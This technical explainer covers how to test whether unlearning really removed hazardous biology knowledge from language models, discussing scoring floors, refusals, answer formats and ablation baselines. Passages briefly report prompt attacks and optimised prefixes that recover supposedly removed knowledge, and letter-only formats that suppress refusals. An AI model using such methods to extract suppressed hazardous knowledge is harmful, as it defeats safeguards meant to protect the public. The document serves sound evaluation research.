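Replies without a usable answer, such as refusals and nonsense, also push the score down if the tester counts them as errors. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, report figures for Zephyr-7B, an open model, after unlearning with RMU. The original model scored 66.5% on WMDP's biology questions. The unlearned model gave a letter on only 36.9% of them, and its score depended on what the researchers did with the rest:

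- 14.3% if every other reply counted as wrong
- 38.7% if they considered only the questions on which it gave a letter
- 30.2% if they took the most probable of the four letters, whatever the model actually wrote.

A guesser who gave a letter on 36.9% of the questions and got a quarter of those right would score 9.2%, so the 14.3% is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. The 38.7% may overstate the model's knowledge, because the model may have given letters mainly on easier questions. The 30.2% is the most useful of the three, since it covers every question.

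Even that figure is about 10 points below what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored on the full biology set. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that RMU also damaged the ability to use clues in the answer options, which a model that only lacked the knowledge would still have.

Letting a model decline to answer does not solve the problem. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, a model unlearned with RMU 62.5%, and a model unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimization) 94.2%. NPO trains a model to make its answers on the forget set less probable. *Leak@k* treats NPO's result as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but a model that had only learned to avoid the subject would also choose that option.

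Ordinary models can also refuse questions that they are able to answer correctly. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put the WMDP questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had undergone unlearning. They first asked each question without its answer options, 10 times to Llama and 8 times to Qwen. Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. The researchers then asked the same questions as multiple choice and told the models to reply with only a letter. The models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had mostly refused before, and they answered the previously refused questions correctly about as often as the others.

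A tester who had treated refusals to the open-ended questions as ignorance would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the knowledge. Requiring the model to answer with a letter is therefore the better way to measure what it knows. This format shows little about what an ordinary user would get from the model, so a test of the safeguard itself should use open-ended questions and count refusals separately.

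### The likeliest letter and the likeliest answer

Even when a model has to choose among the four options, there are at least two reasonable ways to read its choice. Feng and colleagues compare them. Let $q$ be the question, $a_1,\dots,a_4$ the texts of the four answers, and $p$ the full prompt containing the question and the lettered options. *Letter scoring* takes the most probable letter:

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p)$$

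*Text scoring* leaves the options out of the prompt and takes the answer whose text is most probable, averaged over its length $|a_i|$:

$$\arg\max_{i}\; \frac{1}{|a_i|}\,\log \Pr(a_i \mid q)$$

The fill-in version of WMDP uses text scoring.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had undergone unlearning with RMU or NPO, then scored them on WMDP's biology questions by letter and by text. By letter scoring, the models tended to recover the original model's accuracy, which suggests that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge. They did not recover it by text scoring, so the knowledge seemed to be lost. The difference between the two methods was especially clear for NPO.

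A similar gap appeared when the researchers placed an optimised string of text before each question without changing the model's weights. Accuracy was 53.9% by letter scoring but 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote out.

Neither rule should be treated as the true one. When the options are shown, a model only has to recognise the answer, and it can also use clues. O'Brien and colleagues disturbed their filtered models' activations in a way optimised to produce correct answers. This raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not fill-in scores. They suspect that the models were picking up general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Text scoring, by contrast, can underestimate what a model has learned, because the model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the benchmark's wording of it. Low text scores are informative only if the original model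 does clearly better under the same rule.

The answer format can even reverse a comparison between methods. In another test, Feng and colleagues measured how often adding a short text got a model to produce the right answer. When the right letter only had to score higher than the other three, RMU and NPO both reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to score higher than every other token in the model's vocabulary, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate but NPO tended to increase it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise reports that methods with equal multiple-choice results can differ greatly on open-ended questions. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for every format.

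### Measuring the floor

A tester can measure the floor instead of assuming it:

1. Find a model that is known to lack the material and give it the same test. For WMDP's biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models. The reference should be about as good at general examinations as the model under test, because a stronger model can make more use of clues. If the reference knows some of the material, the floor will be too high and the test may report a false absence.
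2. Rotate the options, and record how often each model chooses each letter.
3. Score the original, unlearned and reference models by likeliest letter, by likeliest answer text and by written answers. Count refusals and unusable replies separately.
4. Check the scoring rule by marking a wrong answer as if it were right. Khan and colleagues did this with a lenient rule that accepted any reply containing the correct letter. With the options missing from the prompt, a model scored 87% for the correct letter and 84% for a wrong one, so the rule was measuring almost nothing.
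5. Publish the whole table, including the formats that disagree.

The following figures are invented, for a test of 1,273 questions.

| Format | Original model | Unlearned model | Reference model (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest letter, options rotated | 60% | 30% | 31% |
| Likeliest answer text, options hidden | 45% | 26% | 25% |
| Written answer, refusals counted as wrong | 48% | 3% | 12% |

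In the first row, a tester who assumes a floor of 25% sees that the unlearned model scores 5 points above it. The standard deviation of a guesser's score on 1,273 questions is about 1.2 points, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The original model scored 35 points above the assumed floor, so the tester reports that about a seventh of the knowledge remains.

The unlearned model's score of 30% is 1 point below the measured floor of 31%, which is the score of a model that never had the knowledge. The uncertainty in the difference is about 1.8 points, so the results are indistinguishable, and the tester reports that the knowledge is gone as far as this format can show. In the first report, the tester wrongly concluded from the same 30% that the knowledge was still present, entirely because the floor was assumed rather than measured.

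The second row supports the same conclusion. The third needs more care, because an unlearned model that scores 3% where an ignorant one scores 12% is probably refusing questions that the ignorant model attempts. The tester should publish the refusal rate beside that score and should not count the 9-point gap as further forgetting.

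## Replacing a component's activity with zero, an average, a resample or a fitted constant

A floor score is a baseline for the whole model. To find which part of the network a capability depends on, a tester also needs a baseline for a single component, which is the value that replaces its activation in an ablation. If the model's answers get worse after the replacement, the component seems to have mattered, but how much worse they get depends heavily on the value chosen.

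Some testers use ablation to remove a capability. They make the replacement permanent in a model they intend to release, and they need the hazardous score to fall while everything else stays the same. Others use ablation to find out whether a component still carries a capability, perhaps because an unlearned model scores above the floor and they suspect that component is responsible. They need the damage to reflect only the loss of what the component contributed.

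A badly chosen replacement value can mislead both developers trying to remove a capability and testers trying to locate it. If the value stops the model from handling lettered options, the biology score falls to 25%. The developer will then wrongly think the biology knowledge is gone (a false absence), and the tester will wrongly conclude that the component carries it (a false presence). A replacement that is too mild may leave the capability running, and the tester will then wrongly rule out the component.

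### Four replacement values

Let $x$ be the input, $A(x)$ the component's normal activation and $M(x)$ the output of the intact model. Write $M_A(x,a)$ for the output when the tester sets the component to $a$ and changes nothing else. The four usual replacements are:

- *Zero ablation* sets the component to zero, giving $M_A(x,0)$.
- *Mean ablation* gives $M_A(x,\mu)$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$ is the component's average activation over a set of inputs $D$.
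- *Resample ablation* gives $M_A(x,A(X'))$, where $X'$ is another input, drawn at random from $D$ without regard to $x$.
- *Optimal ablation* gives $M_A(x,a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\big]$$

The fourth method, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), replaces the activation with a constant $a^*$ chosen to minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The loss measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean $\mu$ and adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss. An activation is usually a list of numbers, so $\mu$ and $a^*$ usually are too.

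Three of the four definitions contain $D$, a set of inputs that the tester has to choose. In all four, the replacement does not depend on the question given to the model. *Counterfactual ablation* instead takes the activation from a partner input that the tester writes for each original input, such as the same sentence with different names. The partner shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement still carries some information about the original.

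### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a model. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later components needed. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, and later components may then process the input as if it were a different one. Or the new value may contradict what the other components are carrying and put the network into a state it never reached in training, where it has not learned to behave sensibly.

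A tester who wants to know what a component contributes is interested in the effect of deleting it. Li and Janson prove that replacing the component's activity with the best constant, $a^*$, does no more damage on average than any other replacement that ignores the input. For constants such as zero and the mean, this is true by definition, because $a^*$ is the constant with the lowest average loss. A resampled value is random, but each value the tester might draw is also a constant, and it does at least as much damage as $a^*$. Because the draw is independent of the input, the expected damage is the average over those constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from $a^*$. The argument would fail if the draw depended on the input, because the replacement could then suit each input.

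Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes all the information the component carried about that input. Zero and the best constant therefore delete the same information, so any extra damage from zero must come from spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constant may also cause some spoofing. This would happen if every value the component can take conveys something definite to the later layers, because then no value means "unknown".

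The proof also means that testers do not need to fit the best constant if zero or the mean does almost no damage on the inputs in $D$, because the best constant would do almost none either. In that case, the component carries no information that the model needs to tell those inputs apart, unless other components can take over its work. Large damage from zero does not show that the component carries such information, because the damage may be mostly spoofing.

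### A component that separates "yes" from "no"

Suppose a component outputs 12 when the answer to a question is "yes" and 8 when it is "no", and both answers are equally common. The rest of the network subtracts 10 and uses the result as its log-odds for "yes". Log-odds of $z$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so an output of 12 gives log-odds of 2 and a probability of 88%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer.

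| Replacement | Value that the network receives | Log-odds for "yes" | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 for "yes", 8 for "no" | 2 or −2, always on the right side | 0.13 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 5.00 | 50% |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Resample | 12 or 8 at random | 2 or −2 at random | 1.13 | 50% |
| Best constant | 10 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |

Replacing the activity with zero makes the network assign almost all probability to "no" for every answer. Its loss is close to 0 when "no" is right and 10 when it is wrong, for an average of 5.00. With the mean, the network gives each answer a probability of 50%, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Resampling supplies the right value half the time, with a loss of 0.13, and the wrong value half the time, with a loss of 2.13, for an average of 1.13.

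Accuracy is 50% under all four replacements because each deletes the same information. The mean and the best constant only delete it, which raises the loss by just under 0.6. Zero raises the loss by a further 4.3 and resampling by a further 0.4, all because of spoofing. Li and Janson give a more extreme example where the intact model is certain of its answers. Deleting the information raises the loss by only 0.69, but substituting an activation from the opposite case makes the model certain of the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite.

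Many hazardous-knowledge tests report only accuracy, and by that measure a spoofed network that always gives the same letter can look like one that is guessing. The tester should therefore also record the loss and how often the network gives each letter.

The mean equals the best constant here because the example is symmetrical. More generally, as Li and Janson show, the mean is the best constant if the model's output changes in proportion to the component's activation and the tester measures loss as squared distance. Real networks are seldom so simple. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots how often neurons take each value and shows that some have two peaks, neither at zero. The mean for such a neuron can lie between the peaks, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

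### A component that switches a subject on

In the first example, zero was the worst choice and the mean was ideal, but a different component can reverse this. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every question about hazardous biology and 0 on all other text, and the later layers use the knowledge of hazardous biology stored in them only when they receive the 10. The capability then depends on this component, even though the component itself stores no biology.

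A tester might well average this component's activation over the biology questions in the test. That average is 10, so the ablated model answers exactly as before, and the component looks irrelevant. Resampling from other biology questions gives the same result. So does fitting a constant on biology questions, because fitting selects the value that does the least damage, and 10 does none.

| Replacement | Value that the network receives | Biology knowledge |
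|---|---|---|
| Mean over hazardous-biology questions | 10 | On |
| Resample from hazardous-biology questions | 10 | On |
| Best constant, fitted on hazardous-biology questions | 10 | On |
| Mean over general text, with 1 hazardous text in 1,000 | 0.01 | Off |
| Resample from the same general text | 0 in 999 draws out of 1,000 | Off in nearly every draw |
| Zero | 0 | Off |

Replacing the component's activity with its average over general text turns the knowledge off and shows that the component matters. Replacing it with zero does the same, but only because the component outputs 0 on other subjects. If it output 4 on them, zero would be a value that the network had never received from it. An average over equal numbers of biology questions and other texts would be 5, which the component also never outputs, and only an experiment could show how the network responds to it.

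A formula in Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explains why the two examples come out differently. They split a component's activation into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. In the "yes" or "no" example, $\mu$ is 10 and $\delta(x)$ is 2 or −2. The later layers subtract the 10, so removing it only disrupts their computation. Over the hazardous-biology questions in the second example, $\mu$ is also 10 but $\delta(x)$ is always 0, so $\mu$ is the component's entire contribution. The activations look much the same in both cases, and a tester can distinguish the cases only by changing the value or looking at other inputs.

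The distinction between deletion and spoofing also depends on $D$. If $D$ contains only hazardous-biology questions, the component's activation carries no information about which question the model is reading. All the damage from setting it to zero then counts as spoofing, because the network processes a biology question as if it were about something else. If $D$ also contains other text, the activation carries information about whether the subject is hazardous biology, and at least part of the same damage counts as deletion. A developer worried about misuse wants to find this component, but a method that discards all the damage it classes as spoofing can miss it.

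*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a network in which zeroing and resampling give opposite results for the same connection. The network is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and researchers built it from a known program instead of training it. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. The connection matters only because it carries the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing it destroys that information, so the connection seems essential, while resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection seems useless. Three automatic methods for finding important connections used resampling or an approximation to it. They made mistakes when graded against the list of connections that matter under zeroing, but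 none when graded against the list for resampling.

The inputs that a tester averages over are therefore part of the baseline, and a description of mean ablation is incomplete without them. The number of inputs also matters. Li and Janson averaged each prompt position separately, but only the longest prompt reached the last position. The average there would have been that prompt's own activation, which carries information about the input that the replacement should not depend on, so they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

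### What the choice changed in GPT-2

Li and Janson measured the effects of the four kinds of replacement in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on one narrow task. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives somebody an apple, and it has to name John as the recipient. They replaced the activity of each of 156 components in turn. Most were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the rest were MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

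For the median component, replacing its activity with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling it. Spoofing therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the damage from zero and about two thirds of the damage from the mean.

The choice of replacement also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the best constant, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero. A tester who ranked components by zero ablation would have picked out a noticeably different set. Counterfactual ablation is itself an imperfect standard, since its replacement values still carry some information about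 the original sentence. These results come from a single task in a small, old model, so they indicate how large spoofing can be but not how large it usually is.

Miller and colleagues studied the same task in GPT-2, where earlier researchers had identified a *circuit*, a small set of components that supposedly does the work. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the model's performance survives. Here performance means how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. If $s$ is the score for a name before the model converts scores into probabilities, the surviving share is

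$$\frac{s_{\text{right}}^{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{wrong}}^{\text{circuit}}}{s_{\text{right}}^{\text{model}} - s_{\text{wrong}}^{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

The original researchers replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages and measured how far the model still scored the right name above the wrong one. This margin was 87% of the full model's, which suggests that the circuit produces most of it. Miller and colleagues varied the method in ways that all seem reasonable and got results from below 0%, where the circuit scored the wrong name higher, to above 100%, where its margin for the right name was larger than the full model's.

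Several choices contributed to this spread. The figures were lower with resampling than with averaging, and lower when whole components were ablated rather than the connections between them. The share also rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average, and the original study used only about seven for each sentence template. The result also depended on whether the researchers averaged the preferences before calculating the percentage or calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged.

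Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they do not conclude that any one method is correct. To complete the sentence, GPT-2 has to work out that a name should come next and then decide which name. Every sentence in the test requires a name, so the first step is constant. Replacing a component's activity with its average over those sentences preserves that step and tests only the second, whereas replacing it with zero tests both. The hazardous-biology switch is the same kind of problem, except that the developer cares most about the constant step.

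### Zero and the mean in larger models

More recent studies often report both zero and mean ablation, and the two results sometimes agree closely. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that particular skills depend on. They set random groups of heads to zero, measured each drop in accuracy, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected five of the 1,024 heads for mathematics. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they ablated those five.

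| Replacement | School mathematics problems | Arithmetic | General examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |

The differences between the rows are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The model clearly relies on these heads for mathematics, and the result does not depend on choosing zero as the baseline. Both figures may still include some spoofing, as the averages did in GPT-2, because Bair and colleagues did not fit a best constant.

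Bair and colleagues also searched for heads that WMDP scores depend on, with less success. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top five heads for biology reduced accuracy only from 72.5% to 72.0%. In two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing a single head reduced accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU to about 25%, while scores on three other general tests hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the head probably handles multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whatever the subject. If so, zeroing it would produce a false absence. The model could still know the biology but be unable to show it in this format, and a developer might mistake the lower WMDP score for successful removal of hazardous knowledge.

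Zeroing some other heads did much broader damage. After the researchers zeroed one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered every problem in a programming test with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. The model had obviously stopped using the question properly, but zeroing alone cannot show whether the head carried essential information or the zero itself disrupted the later layers.

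Ablating to zero and ablating to the mean can also give similar results simply because the mean is almost zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. For each pattern, they found the 1% of units that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences, ablated them, and tested whether the model still preferred the correct sentences. In five of the models, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activations in those models were around 0.0001 or less, so the two methods were practically the same intervention. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero.

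Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used an unusual "mean". They took a single average over all units in all layers, using the last word of each correct sentence, and gave that value to every unit they ablated. A value that is typical of the whole network can be very abnormal for a particular unit. This may explain why ablating random units as a control lowered accuracy by an average of 5.82 points with the mean but only 1.68 points with zero. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount with both (7.88 and 7.61 points), so they look much more important than random units when zero is the baseline, but only slightly more important when this mean is.

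Pochinkov and colleagues help explain why the mean is so often close to zero. They examined neurons in the attention layers of three language models and one image model, and found that most had activations spread fairly evenly around zero. In Mistral 7B, they replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word). Accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zero, 50% with the mean and 51% with each neuron's most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% with resampling, but the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so this is a harsher test than resampling from ordinary text.

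A similar pattern appears when researchers replace weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, a 2026 study of deliberately damaged models, reports that replacing weights with the average of the whole weight matrix had almost the same effect as setting them to zero, because that average was close to zero. Using the averages of single rows or columns changed the model's writing more.

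Park and colleagues found that replacing attention heads with averages and replacing them with zero led to different conclusions. They were testing whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason at length, depended on heads that had become active during that training. In a pilot test on competition mathematics, replacing five of these heads with their averages lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. Replacing five heads that were already active in the earlier model had the same effect, so the pilot gave no reason to think the new heads were special. The main experiments used zero, and the two groups differed. On the same competition, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the new heads and to 53.0 without the older ones.

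Park and colleagues give two reasons for preferring zero. They wanted to know what happens when a group of heads is completely off, which zeroing tests directly. They also could not find a sensible set of inputs to average over, because mathematical solutions vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning, and this is a serious practical difficulty. Zeroing did separate the groups, but that is not evidence that it measured them better, since the difference could come from spoofing. When they zeroed the heads that the model used for trivia questions, every mathematics and science score fell to 0, which looks more like a broken network than the loss of a mathematical skill. They rightly treat a large drop only as evidence that the model cannot perform well with the heads completely off, and not as an estimate of what the heads contribute.

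Researchers in 2026 still have no agreed standard baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main experiments and the mean as a check, though it notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, uses the mean for its main experiments and zero as a check, because zero was harsher and gave more variable results. The choice of baseline tends to affect how large a component's effect appears more than which component ranks first. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component of GPT-2 small ranked first for recalling facts whether its activity was replaced with zero, the mean or its activity on another input.

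### Choosing the replacement

Replacing an activation with zero needs no data, and it removes the constant part of the activation as well as the varying part, so it can find a switch that stays on throughout the test. Zero also suits a developer who plans to delete a component from the released model, because the later layers will then receive nothing from it. In networks trained with *dropout*, which sets random activations to zero during training, the later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages the network to spread each job over many components, which makes a capability harder to locate. In other networks, zero may be a value that the component never produces.

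The mean usually keeps the network closer to its normal state than zero does, and it is easy to calculate. It also preserves whatever is constant across the chosen inputs. This is useful if the constant part is general grammar or the format of the test, but it is the mean's main weakness if the constant part is the capability being tested.

Resampling uses only values that the component really produces, although they may not fit with the rest of the network's activations. It tends to insert specific wrong information, which helps a tester find out whether a component controls the answer. If the tester inserts the component's activation from a "yes" question while the network reads a "no" question, and the answer changes to "yes", the component influences the answer. This works best with matched pairs that differ in one respect, as in counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson consider counterfactual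 ablation the best of the earlier methods when good pairs exist, but they note that such pairs are hard to write for broad behaviours. For instance, a tester has to decide which harmless question to pair with a question about a pathogen.

Of the four replacements, the fitted constant comes closest to measuring the effect of deletion alone, and it is the only one supported by a proof. It also takes more computation. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may make the network perform the task in a new way. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by maintaining spare mechanisms. That is reasonable for an ordinary model, but an unlearned model may well contain a mechanism that training has merely suppressed. A tester should at least fit the constant on some questions and measure the damage on others.

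Miller and colleagues think the question determines the right replacement, and their view fits this evidence better than a general preference for any of the four. Li and Janson would object that their method gives a unique answer to one question, how much the model loses without a component's information. They are right once the tester has fixed $D$, but testers of dangerous capabilities often ask a different question.

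| What the tester wants to know | Suitable replacement | Inputs to use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the component help the model tell right answers from wrong ones within the subject? | Best constant, or the mean as a cheaper substitute | Hazardous questions |
| Does the component switch on knowledge of the subject? | Mean | Harmless questions in the same format, or general text |
| Does the component's value control which answer the model gives? | Resample | Matched questions with different answers |
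| How will the model behave after the developer deletes the component? | Zero | None |

For the second question, harmless questions in the same format are usually better than general text. An average over harmless multiple-choice questions should preserve the activity common to all such questions and change only what is specific to hazardous ones. If the head in the small Llama models handles multiple-choice questions on every subject, replacing its activity with its average over MMLU questions should leave much of its function intact. The WMDP score would then fall much less than it did when the head's activity was set to zero, and the developer would learn that the head was not specific to hazardous knowledge.

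Testers can learn more from a disagreement between two replacements than from either result alone. If zeroing the component lowers the score sharply but using its average over harmless questions hardly lowers it at all, the component probably supplies the format or a constant that later layers expect. If using its average over hazardous questions hardly lowers the score but using its average over harmless ones lowers it sharply, the component may signal that the question is about the hazardous subject. The same care applies when a tester zeroes a single direction or feature inside an activation instead of a whole component.

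## Checking an ablation for backup components and abnormal activity

An ablation can mislead a tester even if the replacement value is well chosen. It may do little damage because other components can do the same job, or a lot of damage because the whole model has stopped working. It may also push the network into a state that no real text produces, so that the answer comes from a part that is normally inactive. A tester has to check for each of these problems separately.

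### Backup components

Suppose two components each signal that a question is about virology, and later layers use the model's virology knowledge if they receive either signal. Ablating one component at a time changes nothing, so a tester will conclude that neither matters. A developer who deletes only one will leave the capability intact.

The check is to ablate both at once. If $d(A)$ and $d(B)$ are the drops in score from ablating each component alone, and $d(A,B)$ is the drop from ablating both, the tester calculates

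$$d(A,B) - d(A) - d(B)$$

If losing the signal lowers the score by 40 points, the result here is 40 − 0 − 0 = 40. A positive result suggests that the components can stand in for each other. If the components worked in sequence and each needed the other, ablating either one or both would lower the score by 40 points, and the result would be 40 − 40 − 40 = −40. A result near zero suggests that they contribute independently.

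Testing every pair is rarely practical, because the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form more than 500,000 pairs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) mentions a method by Gong and colleagues that needs fewer tests. The tester ablates the components already found, keeps them ablated, and looks for others whose ablation now does more damage than before.

Fast search methods can easily miss backup components. When Bair and colleagues looked for the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed 100 random groups, each containing about 2% of the heads. Any particular pair of heads had only about a 4% chance of being zeroed together, and the regression treated joint effects as noise. The same approach found little for hazardous biology, where zeroing the top five heads lowered the score by half a point. Backups may be one reason, and the knowledge may also lie mostly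 outside the attention heads. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that those five heads play no part in the model's knowledge of hazardous biology.

The same problem arises with the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from an activation. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary check on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, in which removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be connected with. The paper gives no figures for this check. It suggests that the autoencoder often splits one concept across several features, and that the model can also recover the same information from other words in the text. A tester who wants to show that a feature is irrelevant should therefore remove related features too, at every position in the text.

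### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed that networks seem to compensate for ablations while studying a task in which GPT-2 has to name John as the recipient of Mary's apple. After they ablated the heads that normally supply the name, other heads began to supply it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a language model recalling facts: after they disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the answer. This surprised them because a model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so it seems to gain nothing from being prepared for the loss.

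Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's *direct effect* is the amount that its own output adds to the model's score for the correct next token. If nothing compensated for the ablation, the score would fall by exactly that amount. They define self-repair as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta s - \Delta e$$

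Here $\Delta s$ is the change in the score and $\Delta e$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and the ablation removes all of it, $\Delta e$ is −0.5. If the score then falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda think that incomplete repair does limited harm to searches for important components, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Components of moderate importance may be misclassified.

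Some of this repair happens without a backup component. Before computing its output, a language model rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling magnifies everything else. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head contributes. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their combined contribution is 0.3. Once the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has taken over the head's job.

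Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that the explanation is this kind of cancelling. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers then varied those neurons' activations by a controlled amount, which they call the *dose*. If $a$ is a neuron's normal activation on a statement, and $m$ is the midpoint between $a$ and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

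$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal state, 0 removes the information about the verdict, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

This held for 68 of the 81 later units tested. For 52 of the 68, $\gamma_r$ was negative. Such a unit is a *counterweight*, meaning that it works against the verdict more strongly as the signal from the main neurons gets stronger. Weakening the signal weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, whereas a backup that stayed inactive until the signal disappeared would have produced a bend in the line.

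The dose also makes it easier to see what zero ablation does. The component in the earlier example output 12 for "yes" and 8 for "no", so the midpoint is 10. Replacing its activation with the mean gives a dose of 0 for both answers. Replacing it with zero gives −5 on a "yes" question and 5 on a "no" question, so in both cases the rest of the network receives a "no" signal five times as strong as normal.

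When claiming that a capability is absent, it matters whether a backup or a counterweight made the drop small. A backup means that the capability survived the ablation, while a counterweight may only mean that the test understated the component's role. The evidence for counterweights is good for true-or-false verdicts, and seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the researchers could test on the name task also fitted the straight line. They did not test longer answers or hazardous knowledge, so genuine backups may still be common there.

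Joint ablation is useful in both cases. In the models with two main neurons, changing both affected the later units more than changing either one alone, sometimes by more than the sum of the two separate effects. When the researchers changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

### Damage to the whole model

Removing almost any part of a network can lower its scores a little, so a tester needs to know how much damage removing the same number of randomly chosen components would do. When Bair and colleagues zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Zeroing the five heads selected for mathematics lowered it by 40.6 points. The difference is about six standard deviations, so the larger drop is not just the effect of losing any five heads. One random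 set is not enough for this control because the damage varies so much between sets. With this much variation, a drop of 10 points from selected heads would have been very weak evidence that they mattered more than random ones.

A component can pass this control without being specific to the capability. Zeroing one head in the second layer of the same model lowered its average score on two mathematics tests by 81 points, far more than zeroing the random sets did. But it also lowered programming scores by 63 points and general examination scores by 38. Zeroing the head had broken the model generally, which researchers could not have known from the mathematics tests alone.

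The tests of other subjects should include some in the same format as the hazardous questions. In the two smaller Llama models, for example, only the drop in MMLU scores showed that the head behind the low WMDP scores was not specific to hazardous knowledge.

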